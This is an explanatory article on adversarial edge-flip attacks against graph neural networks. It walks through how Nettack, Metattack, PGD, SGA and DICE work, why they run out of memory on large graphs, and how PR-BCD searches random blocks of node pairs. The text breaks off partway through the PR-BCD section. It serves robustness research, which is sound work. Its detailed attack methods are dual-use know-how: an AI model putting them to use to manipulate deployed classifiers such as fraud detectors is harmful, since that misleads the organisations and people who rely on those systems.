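# Sparsity-aware first-order attacks on large graphs: why earlier attacks did not scale and what changed

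## Graph neural networks and attacks on their edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as papers linked by citations or bank accounts linked by payments. It classifies each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Since the model relies on the connections, anyone who can add or delete a few of them may be able to change its predictions.

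Researchers began to study edge attacks on graph neural networks (GNNs) in 2018. For the next three years they worked mostly on graphs of at most about 20,000 nodes, because the usual methods stored a number for every possible pair of nodes. Then Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, published two attacks, PR-BCD and GR-BCD, that keep only a small random block of the possible pairs in memory. With PR-BCD they attacked all the nodes of a 2.5-million-node graph at once, and single nodes in a graph of 111 million. Both attacks are first-order, meaning that they choose which edges to change using the gradient of a loss, or how fast the model's error would grow as each edge changes. They are also sparsity-aware, meaning that they exploit how few of the possible edges a real graph contains.

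### Classifying papers by their citations

The standard test problem comes from citation networks. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, treated each document as a node and each citation as an undirected edge. A node's features record which words occur in the document. The model receives the features of every document and all the citations, but labels for only 20 documents per topic, and predicts the topics of the rest.

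Citations help classify papers by subject because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, measured this benefit on a network of computer science papers with 40 subject areas. A classifier that used only the text features got 55.5% of the test papers right, while a GNN that also used the citations got 71.7%, a gain that depends on the edges being trustworthy.

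The GNN in that comparison was Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), which remains the usual first target for attacks. It works in layers. In each layer every node collects a vector of numbers from each neighbour and from itself, adds them up with fixed weights, and transforms the sum. For a node $v$ the step is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

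Here $h_u^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $u$ at layer $l$, which starts as the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. The number $\tilde d_u$ is the degree of $u$ (how many neighbours it has) plus one, so a node with many neighbours contributes less to each of them. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds learned weights, shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the softmax function turns each node's scores, called logits, into class probabilities that add up to one.

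For all nodes at once, the same step is $H^{(l+1)} = \sigma(\hat A H^{(l)} W^{(l)})$. The adjacency matrix $A$ is the $n$ by $n$ matrix with a 1 wherever two of the $n$ nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding each node's link to itself and applying the degree weights turns $A$ into $\hat A$. Most other GNNs also collect and combine messages, a pattern called message passing, and differ mainly in how they combine them.

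A two-layer GCN lets information travel two steps. In a chain of five papers, A–B–C–D–E, D receives C's vector in the first layer and E receives D's in the second, so the words of paper C influence the predicted topic of E. The words of A and B do not, because those papers are more than two steps from E.

Adding a citation between A and C gives C another neighbour, so its $\tilde d$ rises from 3 to 4, and the weight on its message to D falls from $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 3} \approx 0.33$ to $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 4} \approx 0.29$. This changes D's vector in the first layer and E's in the second. The probabilities for E therefore shift, even though E is two steps from the nearer end of the new edge and its own citations have not changed. In this small network, the new edge affects all five papers.

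In larger networks, the reach of a changed edge depends on the model's depth. Bahi (2026) observes in the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that most successful models have two to four layers, and that the number of nodes within $k$ steps grows roughly as the average degree to the power $k$. A network of Amazon products that Geisler and colleagues attacked has about 50 neighbours per node, so three steps would reach some 129,000 products by this crude estimate. The true number is lower because neighbourhoods overlap. The influence also weakens with distance, and an attacker targeting one node usually does best to change that node's own edges.

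### The attack as an optimisation problem

The first study of attacks on GNNs for networks whose nodes carry features was that of Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Their example was a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them so that the model misjudges another account, one the fraudster does not control. They called this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack on the target's own edges and features. Their method, Nettack, could alter both edges and features. Geisler and colleagues restrict the attacker to edges and state the problem as

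$$\max_{\tilde A \,:\; \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \,\le\, \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X)\big)$$

The attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix $\tilde A$ that maximizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of the model's error. The trained model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and the node features $X$ stay fixed. The budget $\Delta$ caps $\|\tilde A - A\|_0$, the number of entries in which $\tilde A$ differs from the original matrix $A$. Each change is an edge flip, which adds or removes an edge. In an undirected graph, one flip changes two entries because the matrix lists each edge once from each end. Zügner and colleagues count changes in only one half of the matrix, so a flip uses one unit of budget, and Geisler and colleagues likewise search only one half.

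Papers usually give a relative budget $\varepsilon$, the number of flips as a fraction of the existing edges, because a flip count is hard to interpret without the size of the network. On a network with 7,981 edges, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows 80 flips.

Checking every possible set of edge flips becomes impractical as a graph grows. Five nodes have ten possible pairs, so with at most two flips there are 55 altered networks to check. With 2,810 nodes there are nearly four million pairs, and almost eight trillion ways to flip just two of them. A first-order attack avoids this search by treating the entries of the table as if they could take values between 0 and 1. The attacker can then compute a gradient, which estimates for each pair how much the loss would rise if that entry changed slightly, and flip the pairs with the highest estimates. This requires a loss that changes smoothly. Accuracy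 stays constant until a node's classification changes from right to wrong, so the attacker maximises a smooth substitute called the surrogate loss.

### What the attacker targets, when, and with what knowledge

A local attack tries to change the prediction for a single node, and its relative budget is a fraction of that node's degree. A global attack tries to lower the accuracy over many nodes with one shared budget, so the attacker must also choose which nodes to use its edge flips on.

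Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training, so the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so $\theta$ depends on the altered graph $\tilde A$. This makes poisoning harder to compute, because evaluating each candidate change would in principle require retraining the model.

Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the more realistic case for node classification because the nodes to be classified are already in the network during training, so the model normally learns from the manipulated network. This argument fits a citation network that is classified once, but it fits less well when a trained model keeps running while new accounts and products arrive, as in many deployed systems. Geisler and colleagues mainly study evasion.

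At small budgets, evasion and poisoning can have similar success rates. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested several local attacks on Cora, a small citation network, with a budget of one change per target and only targets that a GCN had classified correctly. Nettack made the GCN misclassify 30% of them by evasion and 33% by poisoning. Some of the poisoning figure may be due to retraining, which can change a few borderline predictions by itself.

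Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network, the labels and the model's parameters. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a surrogate model and attacks that, hoping the same flips will fool the real one. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels and can at most observe the model's predictions.

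Ngo and colleagues call the white-box assumption strong but often unrealistic, and run their own benchmark in the grey-box setting. The assumption does often seem unrealistic, since few outsiders know the exact weights of a bank's fraud detector, for example. Geisler and colleagues also cite the need for perfect knowledge as a reason that publishing their attacks carries little risk.

White-box attacks are still worth studying because they help defenders find the worst case. A fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can, so the white-box case limits how much damage any attacker could do. A defence that works only while its details are secret may fail once they leak. The same analysis also applies to accidental errors, since it measures how much harm the worst set of wrong or missing edges could do.

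### Measuring the damage

For a single node the usual measure is the margin, the probability that the model gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class:

$$\psi = p_{c^*} - \max_{c \neq c^*} p_c$$

where $c^*$ is the correct class. Suppose a model gives a paper's true topic 0.60 and the other two topics 0.30 and 0.10. The margin is 0.30. If an attack moves the probabilities to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, the margin falls to −0.10, and a negative margin means that the model now misclassifies the paper. Some losses use the same difference computed on the logits instead of the probabilities. The sign is the same either way, but the logit version has no fixed upper or lower limit.

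Adversarial accuracy measures the strength of a global attack. It is the share of test nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack. On the citation network Cora ML, for example, PR-BCD with a relative budget of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of Geisler and colleagues' GCN from 0.827 before the attack to 0.645 after it.

Adversarial accuracy measured with a first-order attack is only an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst possible attack. First-order methods only approximate the optimisation problem, so a better search might have found edge flips that did more harm. A high adversarial accuracy can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

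### Six networks and two ways to store them

Geisler and colleagues ran their experiments on six networks. Cora ML, Citeseer and PubMed are small citation networks that most earlier work used. The other three come from a collection by Hu and colleagues, who built it because the common test networks were much smaller than those used in industry. The arXiv network links computer science papers by citation. The Products network links items that Amazon customers buy together, sorted into 47 categories. Papers100M is a citation network of 111 million papers, about 1.5 million of which are labeled with one of 172 subject areas.

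| Network | Nodes | Edge entries in the adjacency matrix | Edges, each counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,810 | 15,962 | 7,981 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 7,336 | 3,668 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 88,648 | 44,324 |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 1,166,243 |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 123,718,280 | 61,859,140 |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 1,615,685,872 | 1,615,685,872 |

The two edge columns differ for the undirected networks because each undirected edge fills two entries. The arXiv and Papers100M networks are directed, since one paper cites the other, so each citation fills one entry. Published edge counts vary for this reason. Hu and colleagues give Products 61.9 million edges, while Geisler and colleagues give it 123.7 million. The node counts of the three small networks cover only the largest connected part of each, meaning the largest group of nodes in which a path of edges joins every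 pair, so Citeseer has 2,110 nodes here and 3,327 in Kipf and Welling's experiments.

A computer can hold an adjacency matrix in two ways. For the chain A–B–C–D–E the full table is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dense storage keeps all 25 entries, including the zeros. Sparse storage keeps only the eight entries that are 1, each with its row, column and value. Geisler and colleagues count 4 bytes for a dense entry and 20 bytes for a sparse one, so for five papers the dense table is smaller, at 100 bytes against 160.

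Sparse storage takes less space than a dense table when fewer than one entry in five is a 1. The share is far lower in real networks, at about one in 500 in Cora ML and one in 7.6 million in Papers100M. The difference in space grows with the size of the graph because the dense table grows with the square of the number of nodes, while the sparse list grows with the number of edges.

Kipf and Welling's GCN runs on the sparse edge list because absent edges carry no messages. But an attacker could add an edge at any zero off the diagonal of the adjacency matrix, and the sparse list has no place to store a gradient for those zeros.

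## Why early attacks ran out of memory

An attacker who wants a gradient for every pair of nodes has to use dense storage. Geisler and colleagues estimated that such an attack needs around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, which has about 20,000 nodes. A network with ten times as many nodes would need about a hundred times as much memory. Before 2021, researchers had found several ways to attack larger networks, but each required giving something up, such as the ability to add edges, attack many nodes at once, or use the real model's gradient.

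### A gradient for an edge that does not exist

An undirected graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and each pair either has an edge or does not, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible graphs. Five nodes give 1,024 graphs, while the 2,810 papers in the Cora ML citation network give a number with more than a million digits. A first-order attack avoids searching all these graphs by computing a gradient.

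The attacker runs the model once and then uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how strongly each input number affects it. One backpropagation calculation covers every pair of nodes.

It may seem odd that an absent edge has a gradient at all. Consider a single layer without the degree weights. Node $u$ adds up messages from the other nodes, $s_u = \sum_v A_{uv}\, m_v$, where $m_v$ is the vector that $v$ would send along an edge. If $A_{uv}$ rose slightly above 0, a little of $m_v$ would enter the sum. The effect on the loss is therefore

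$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}} = g_u \cdot m_v$$

where $g_u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $s_u$. This product exists whether $A_{uv}$ is 0 or 1. In the chain A–B–C–D–E, suppose that $g_A = (0.5, -0.2)$ and that paper E would send $m_E = (1, 2)$. The gradient for the missing citation between A and E is $0.5 \cdot 1 - 0.2 \cdot 2 = 0.1$, so adding a little of that edge would raise the loss. A full GCN adds similar terms for each layer, for the opposite direction of the edge and for the degree weights.

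Each of these values takes little computation, but there are $n^2$ of them, and standard software returns gradients only for numbers it already holds as inputs. The sparse list of the chain has eight entries, so it yields eight gradients. To get a gradient for A–E, the attacker must first add that pair to the list with the value 0. A list with every pair added would take five times as much memory as the dense table it was meant to avoid, because a sparse entry takes 20 bytes and a dense one takes 4.

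An attacker who only deletes edges does not have this problem, since the sparse list already holds every existing edge. But deletions alone limit the attack, because a paper in Citeseer has between three and four neighbours on average and could gain any of about 2,100 new ones. When the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) could either insert or delete edges on Cora ML, about 81% of its flips were insertions. Most of the useful candidates are therefore zeros in the adjacency matrix.

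### Three attacks that fill the whole table

The simplest attack is the greedy gradient attack. The attacker computes the gradient for every pair of nodes and reverses the sign for existing edges, because flipping one of those lowers its entry from 1 to 0. The attacker then flips the pair with the highest value. Each flip changes the degrees and vectors of nearby nodes, so the attacker must recompute all the gradients before the next one. Dai, Li and colleagues proposed an early attack of this type, GradArgmax, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018). Geisler and colleagues call their version greedy FGSM, after the fast gradient sign method for attacking image classifiers.

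The greedy attack needs memory for $n^2$ values and a full pass over them for every flip. On PubMed, a relative budget of 0.1 allows 4,432 flips. The table has 389 million entries, so the attacker computes about 1.7 trillion gradient values in total and uses 4,432 of them.

Metattack, the method of Zügner and Günnemann, is a poisoning attack, so the attacker needs to know how a flip would affect the loss after training. Training is itself a series of small calculations, each of which depends on the graph:

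$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A, X)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. After $T$ steps, the adjacency matrix has influenced the loss directly through the model's final predictions and indirectly through every earlier weight update. Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter and captures both effects by backpropagating through the whole training run. The resulting gradient is called a meta-gradient.

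The attacker first trains a simplified GCN as a surrogate model and uses it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes. For each flip, the attacker retrains the surrogate from random weights, typically for 100 steps, and computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes. The attacker then flips the pair with the highest value among those the constraints allow. Flipping whole edges one at a time keeps the graph sparse between rounds, whereas an ordinary gradient step would give almost every pair a fractional weight.

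The extra computation makes the attack more damaging. Changing 5% of Cora ML's edges raised the error rate of a GCN trained on the altered graph from 16.6% to 24.5%. When Zügner and Günnemann ignored the influence of the graph on the weights and used an ordinary gradient, the error rate reached only 17.2%.

Metattack's memory grows as $n^2 + T|\theta|$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $T$ the number of training steps and $|\theta|$ the number of weights. The second term arises because backpropagation needs the weights from every training step. It soon becomes unimportant as graphs grow, because the surrogate has only one weight per feature and class. On Cora ML, that is 20,153 weights, so 100 training steps require storing about two million numbers, compared with 7.9 million entries in the $n \times n$ table. PubMed has fewer features and classes, so 100 steps require only 150,000 numbers,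 compared with 389 million entries.

Zügner and Günnemann also tried an approximation that needs less memory because it adds up ordinary gradients during training without keeping the old weights. This removes the second term but leaves the $n^2$. They used it on PubMed, with 30 training steps instead of 100, and raised the GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%. They estimated that their attacks could handle roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. They noted that only a fraction of the pairs are promising, so an attacker could save a great deal by filtering them before computing gradients, but left this for later work.

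The third attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It gives each of the $n(n-1)/2$ node pairs a flip probability, adjusts all the probabilities together while keeping their sum within the budget, and samples the actual flips from them at the end. For PubMed, it needs 194 million probabilities.

Adjusting every pair at once takes less time than the greedy attack because the number of steps no longer depends on the budget. At 500 steps, the number Geisler and colleagues use for their own global attacks, PGD makes about a ninth as many passes over PubMed's table as the greedy attack does with its 4,432 flips. But until the final draw, many pairs may have a small probability and therefore a fractional edge. A model that normally processes PubMed's 88,648 edge entries may then have to process 389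 million.

### From gigabytes to an exabyte

PubMed's adjacency matrix has $19{,}717^2$ entries and takes 1.56 GB at 4 bytes per entry. The table below compares the matrix size for all six networks with the size of the sparse list at 20 bytes per edge entry.

| Network | Dense table | Sparse list | Dense size divided by sparse size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 31.6 MB | 0.32 MB | 99 |
| Citeseer | 17.8 MB | 0.15 MB | 121 |
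| PubMed | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB | 877 |
| arXiv | 115 GB | 23.3 MB | 4,900 |
| Products | 24 TB | 2.47 GB | 9,700 |
| Papers100M | 49 PB | 32.3 GB | 1.5 million |

These figures are for one matrix, but an attack needs many of the same size. Geisler and colleagues' 20 GB for PubMed amounts to about 13. Besides the original matrix, the attack has to store the flip variables, the altered matrix, the version with degree weights, and gradients for these. Backpropagation also has to keep intermediate results in memory until it has used them.

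The same multiple gives a rough estimate of the memory needed for larger graphs. It gives 1.5 TB for arXiv, where Geisler and colleagues estimate around 1 TB from their measurements of PGD, and some 300 TB for Products. For Papers100M it gives about 0.6 exabytes, in line with their estimate of roughly 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes). Their graphics cards had 11 GB and 32 GB of memory.

The number of nodes an attacker can handle grows only with the square root of the memory, so better hardware has a limited effect. If 19,717 nodes take 20 GB, a 32 GB card can handle about 25,000. Ten times the memory allows about three times as many nodes. More compact storage is limited in the same way. Keeping only one half of the symmetric table would halve the memory, and using 2-byte numbers would halve it again. Together they would double the largest possible network, to perhaps 50,000 nodes on the 32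 GB card, which is still less than a third of the nodes in arXiv.

The attacker could also compute the table a few rows at a time and keep only the best candidates. That solves the memory problem for a greedy attack but does not reduce the computation time. On arXiv, a relative budget of 0.1 allows about 117,000 flips, and each would require a pass over 28.7 billion entries, for a total of more than three quadrillion gradient values.

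Working with a large graph can take a lot of memory even with sparse storage. The edge list of Products takes 2.5 GB, yet Geisler and colleagues needed almost 30 GB just to train a three-layer GCN on it, because the model also stores vectors for 2.4 million nodes at every layer. But this memory use grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph, and running the model requires it even without an attack.

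Ngo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many attack and defence methods still do not scale well to large graphs. They noted that most early attacks used networks of fewer than 5,000 nodes, well below the limit that memory imposed.

### Nettack scores one target at a time

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, does not need the $n^2$ table. It targets a single node and replaces the real model with one simple enough that the attack can calculate the effect of each flip exactly.

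The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function $\sigma$. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the scores of all nodes become $\hat A^2 X W$. Since Nettack keeps $XW$ fixed while it evaluates edges, it can compute this part once and call it $C$. The scores of the target $v_0$ depend only on $C$ and on row $v_0$ of $\hat A^2$, which is zero except for nodes within two steps of the target. The attacker tries to maximise

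$$\max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} [\hat A^2 C]_{v_0 c} - [\hat A^2 C]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class. This is the margin with its sign reversed, computed on the logits, so a positive value means that the surrogate misclassifies the target.

For each allowed flip, Nettack computes what this value would be after the flip. Multiplying the matrices again each time would be far too slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates an entry of $\hat A^2$ in a number of operations that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The attacker applies the flip with the highest score and repeats until the budget runs out. Nettack uses a similar shortcut to check that each flip leaves the degree distribution almost unchanged, so that the attack is hard to notice.

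Nettack compares the outcomes of whole flips, so it avoids a weakness of gradients, which describe only very small changes to an entry. Its edge search is therefore, strictly speaking, not first-order. However, the scores are exact only for the surrogate, and the real GCN may react differently.

Nettack uses little extra memory, and its main cost is time. The running time grows as

$$\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (n \cdot t + D)$$

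where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of nodes the attacker controls, $t$ is the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and $D$ is the number of features, which Nettack can also change. Suppose the attacker controls only the target, and estimate $t$ as the square of the average degree. On Cora ML each flip then takes around 90,000 entry updates. On Products it takes about six billion, for one flip against one product. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) likewise concludes that Nettack cannot handle large graphs because of its running time.

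Nettack is even less suited to a global attack. For comparison, Zügner and Günnemann picked a random unlabelled node for each flip and let Nettack consider changes anywhere in the network. Time and memory then grew with $n^3$. When allowed to change 5% of the edges, the attack finished on Citeseer but did not finish within three days on Cora ML, which has 2,810 nodes.

### Smaller searches and what they gave up

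*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie et al., 2020) returned to gradients but computed them on only a small part of the graph. Its attack, SGA, extracts a subgraph around the target that contains all the nearby edges, as candidates for deletion, and some nodes not yet connected to the target, as candidates for insertion. SGA takes these nodes from the class to which the surrogate assigns the second-highest probability for the target, and keeps the $\Delta$ nodes whose potential edges to the target have the largest gradients.

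The class is a sensible choice because misclassification into it is usually the easiest to cause. Finding the best nodes in it may still require checking a large share of the network, but the attacker considers only possible edges to one target, so the work grows with $n$ rather than $n^2$ and can be done in batches.

SGA's surrogate is a simplified graph convolution, which with two layers is the same model as Nettack's. Li and colleagues found that such a model can be so confident that its gradient almost vanishes. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 10. Its probability is then 0.99995, and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the remaining 0.00005. SGA therefore divides the logits by a scale factor. In this example, a factor of 5 would lower the probability to 0.88 and leave a usable gradient.

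With these savings, Li and colleagues attacked single nodes in a network of around 200,000 nodes. But the savings also meant that SGA could not attack many nodes with a shared budget and could insert edges only to a few preselected nodes. Its memory use also depends on which nodes are near the target. In many real networks, a few nodes have a very large number of neighbours, and if one of them is close to the target, the subgraph can cover much of the network. On Products, Geisler and colleagues found that SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB with three message-passing steps and typically more than 32 GB with four.

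Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, divided the graph into parts so that the attacker does not have to hold the whole problem in memory at once. They used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large optimisation problem into smaller ones, solves them in turn, and penalises disagreement between their solutions.

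Partitioning saves memory but does not reduce the number of node pairs. Dividing arXiv's nodes into 100 equal groups would split the adjacency matrix into 10,000 tiles of about 11 MB each. Each tile fits easily on a graphics card, but an attacker who wants to consider every edge still has to visit all 10,000. Geisler and colleagues accordingly give the running time of Feng and colleagues' attack as quadratic in $n$. On Papers100M, the attack would have to process 12 quadrillion entries, whatever the tile size.

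Dai and colleagues had already attacked a network of 2.5 million nodes in 2018, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. This approach suits an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters and so cannot compute a gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes their method, RL-S2V, as a game with a limited number of moves. The state is the current graph and the target node, and each move adds or removes one edge. The reward is zero until the last move, and then positive if the model's prediction for the target has changed.

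The program learns to estimate the eventual reward of each possible move and chooses the move with the highest estimate. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), RL-S2V feeds learned vectors that describe the graph into a deep Q-network, a neural network trained to predict these rewards. This method doesn't require a table of gradients, but in principle every pair of nodes is a possible move, and a graph with 2.5 million nodes has about three trillion pairs.

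Dai and colleagues avoided that number by shrinking the task. As Geisler and colleagues point out, the attack on the large network, which recorded financial transactions, could delete only one edge and had to consider only the part of the graph that can influence the target's prediction. The candidates were therefore existing edges close to one node, and the size of the rest of the network hardly mattered. The result showed that a model on a large network can be vulnerable to a very small change, but it could not show what an attacker might achieve by adding edges, or with a budget large enough to affect the accuracy of the whole model.

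DICE picks edge flips at random instead of searching for the best ones. The name stands for "delete internally, connect externally", and the method comes from work by Waniek and colleagues (2018) on hiding people and communities in social networks. Each flip either deletes an edge between two nodes of the same class or adds one between two nodes of different classes. In Geisler and colleagues' version, 60% of the budget goes to additions, and no deletion may leave a node without neighbours. Time and memory grow only with the number of flips.

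DICE needs no access to the model, but it needs the true class of every node, including those the model has yet to classify. Zügner and Günnemann note that none of the attacks they compared it with had this much information. DICE uses the labels to determine which kinds of edges to change. A GNN for citation networks relies on papers citing others on the same subject, and each DICE flip slightly weakens that pattern.

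Metattack's flips mostly follow the same pattern, although nothing in the method requires it. On Cora ML, 71% of its flips joined nodes of different classes and another 15% separated nodes of the same class, so DICE could have made about 87% of them. Metattack still did considerably more damage with the same budget, so much of an attack's strength comes from choosing which of the millions of edges that fit the pattern to flip, and that choice requires a gradient. On Products and Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues had to use DICE as the baseline for their local attack because Nettack could not scale to graphs that large.

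## Searching a small random block of possible edges

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) works on a few million node pairs at a time. In each epoch, it computes gradients for a random block of pairs, keeps the pairs that look most harmful and replaces the others with new random ones. The extra memory it needs depends on the block size, which the attacker chooses, rather than on the square of the number of nodes.

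### A limited budget leaves the table almost empty

Geisler and colleagues describe the attack as a search for a matrix $P$ of edge flips, which has a 1 for every pair the attacker flips and a 0 everywhere else:

$$\max_{P \in \{0,1\}^{n\times n},\; \sum P \,\le\, \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A \oplus P, X)\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or, so each 1 in $P$ flips the corresponding entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

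The entries of $P$ must sum to at most $\Delta$, so at most $\Delta$ of them can be 1. On arXiv, a relative budget of 0.1 allows about 117,000 flips among 14.3 billion unordered node pairs, so more than 99.999% of the entries in any solution are zero. An attacker who knew in advance which entries would end up as 1 could store only those. PR-BCD starts with a random guess at these entries and revises it in every epoch.

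### Flip probabilities and fractional edges

PR-BCD borrows its treatment of edges from the PGD attack. During the search, each entry of $P$ can take any value $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The value serves as an edge weight while the search runs and as the probability of a flip at the end. Exclusive or has no meaning for fractions, so a signed addition replaces it:

$$A_{ij} \oplus p_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij} + p_{ij} & \text{if } A_{ij} = 0 \\ A_{ij} - p_{ij} & \text{if } A_{ij} = 1 \end{cases}$$

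With a flip probability of 0.3, an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge's weight drops to 0.7. A probability of 1 gives the same result as exclusive or. The GNN multiplies each message by the weight of its edge, so the loss changes smoothly as the probabilities change. A positive gradient means that a flip looks harmful, whether it would add or delete the edge.

The PyTorch Geometric library's version of the attack does this with sparse lists. It appends the block to the list of existing edges, adds up the weights of any pair that occurs twice, and replaces every weight $w$ above 1 with $2 - w$. An existing edge with a flip probability of 0.3 therefore gets a weight of 1.3 and then 0.7. If the flip probability were exactly zero, an existing edge would have a weight of 1, and the code could not identify it as a candidate for deletion. Some sparse operations also discard entries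 with zero weight. The code avoids both problems by starting every pair at a flip probability of 0.0000001.

### One epoch of the attack

The attack begins by drawing $b$ random node pairs, all with flip probabilities close to zero. An epoch then has four steps:

1. Run the GNN on the graph with the current edge weights and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the pairs in the block, multiply it by a learning rate, and add the result to the flip probabilities.
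3. Lower the probabilities as far as necessary to meet the budget.
4. Keep the pairs with the highest probabilities and replace the others with new random pairs.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$p_t = \Pi_\Delta\big(p_{t-1} + \alpha_t \nabla_p \mathcal{L}\big)$$

where $p_t$ holds the $b$ probabilities after epoch $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection onto the budget. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of flips, so the projection makes sure that this sum is at most $\Delta$ and that each probability lies between 0 and 1.

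Many sets of probabilities meet these conditions, and the projection picks the one closest to where the gradient step ended. Xu and colleagues proved that the attacker can find it by subtracting the same number $\lambda$ from every probability and then cutting off the results at 0 and 1:

$$\Pi_\Delta(p)_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, p_i - \lambda)\big)$$

If cutting off the values at 0 and 1 meets the budget, $\lambda$ is 0. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the number that makes the values sum to exactly $\Delta$. The proof treats $\lambda$ as a penalty on each unit of budget used. For a single pair with old value $p_i$ and new value $s_i$, the attacker minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - p_i)^2 + \lambda s_i$, and the minimum is at $s_i = p_i - \lambda$. The penalty $\lambda$ is the same for every pair because all pairs share one budget.

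Suppose a block has four pairs, the budget is one flip, and the gradient step has produced probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. They sum to 2.2, which is 1.2 over the budget. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 1. Dividing all four by 2.2 would also meet the budget, but would leave about 0.41, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.14. Subtraction is more useful here because it reduces the probabilities of weak candidates to zero.

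At most half of the block may stay for the next epoch, so the pairs with 0.6 and 0.3 remain, and two new pairs with probabilities near zero replace the other two. Suppose the next gradient step produces 0.7 and 0.3 for the old pairs and 0.9 and 0.1 for the new ones. The sum is 2.0, so the excess is 1.0. Subtracting 0.25 from each is not enough, because the last value can fall by only 0.1 and the other three would still sum to 1.15. The right value of $\lambda$ is again 0.3, which gives 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 0. One of the new pairs is now the strongest candidate, and one of the old pairs has dropped to zero.

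With millions of pairs, the attacker finds $\lambda$ by bisection, repeatedly trying the middle of an interval and keeping the half that must contain $\lambda$. In the first epoch of this example, $\lambda$ lies between −0.7 and 0.9. Finding it to within 0.00001 takes 18 halvings, each with one pass over the block.

### Replacing weak candidates

When resampling, the attack keeps every pair with a probability above zero, unless these make up more than half of the block, in which case it keeps only the half with the highest probabilities. It replaces the rest, so each epoch brings in between $b/2$ and $b$ new pairs. Geisler and colleagues call this survival of the fittest and leave more sophisticated rules to future work.

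A new pair starts near zero and gets one gradient step. If that step is smaller than $\lambda$, the projection returns the pair to zero and the attack replaces it. The attack therefore keeps or drops most pairs based on a single gradient, which depends on the other flips in the block at that moment. A flip that does harm only together with another flip is unlikely to stay unless both are in the block at the same time.

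This selection depends on the learning rate. If the rate is very small, the probabilities never add up to the budget, so part of it goes unused. A very large rate pushes the probabilities of a few pairs to 1 in a single epoch, which leaves little of the budget for other pairs. Geisler and colleagues scale the rate with the budget so that the same base setting works for small and large attacks.

For their global attacks, they run 500 epochs and stop resampling after 400. The last 100 epochs fine-tune the probabilities of a fixed block, with no new candidates added. In PyTorch Geometric, the learning rate is divided by the square root of the number of fine-tuning epochs so far, so it reaches a tenth of its original value in the hundredth. Fine-tuning starts from the best block so far, which may not be the latest one. To find it, the code flips the $\Delta$ most probable pairs in each epoch's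 block outright and measures the result.

### Turning probabilities into flips

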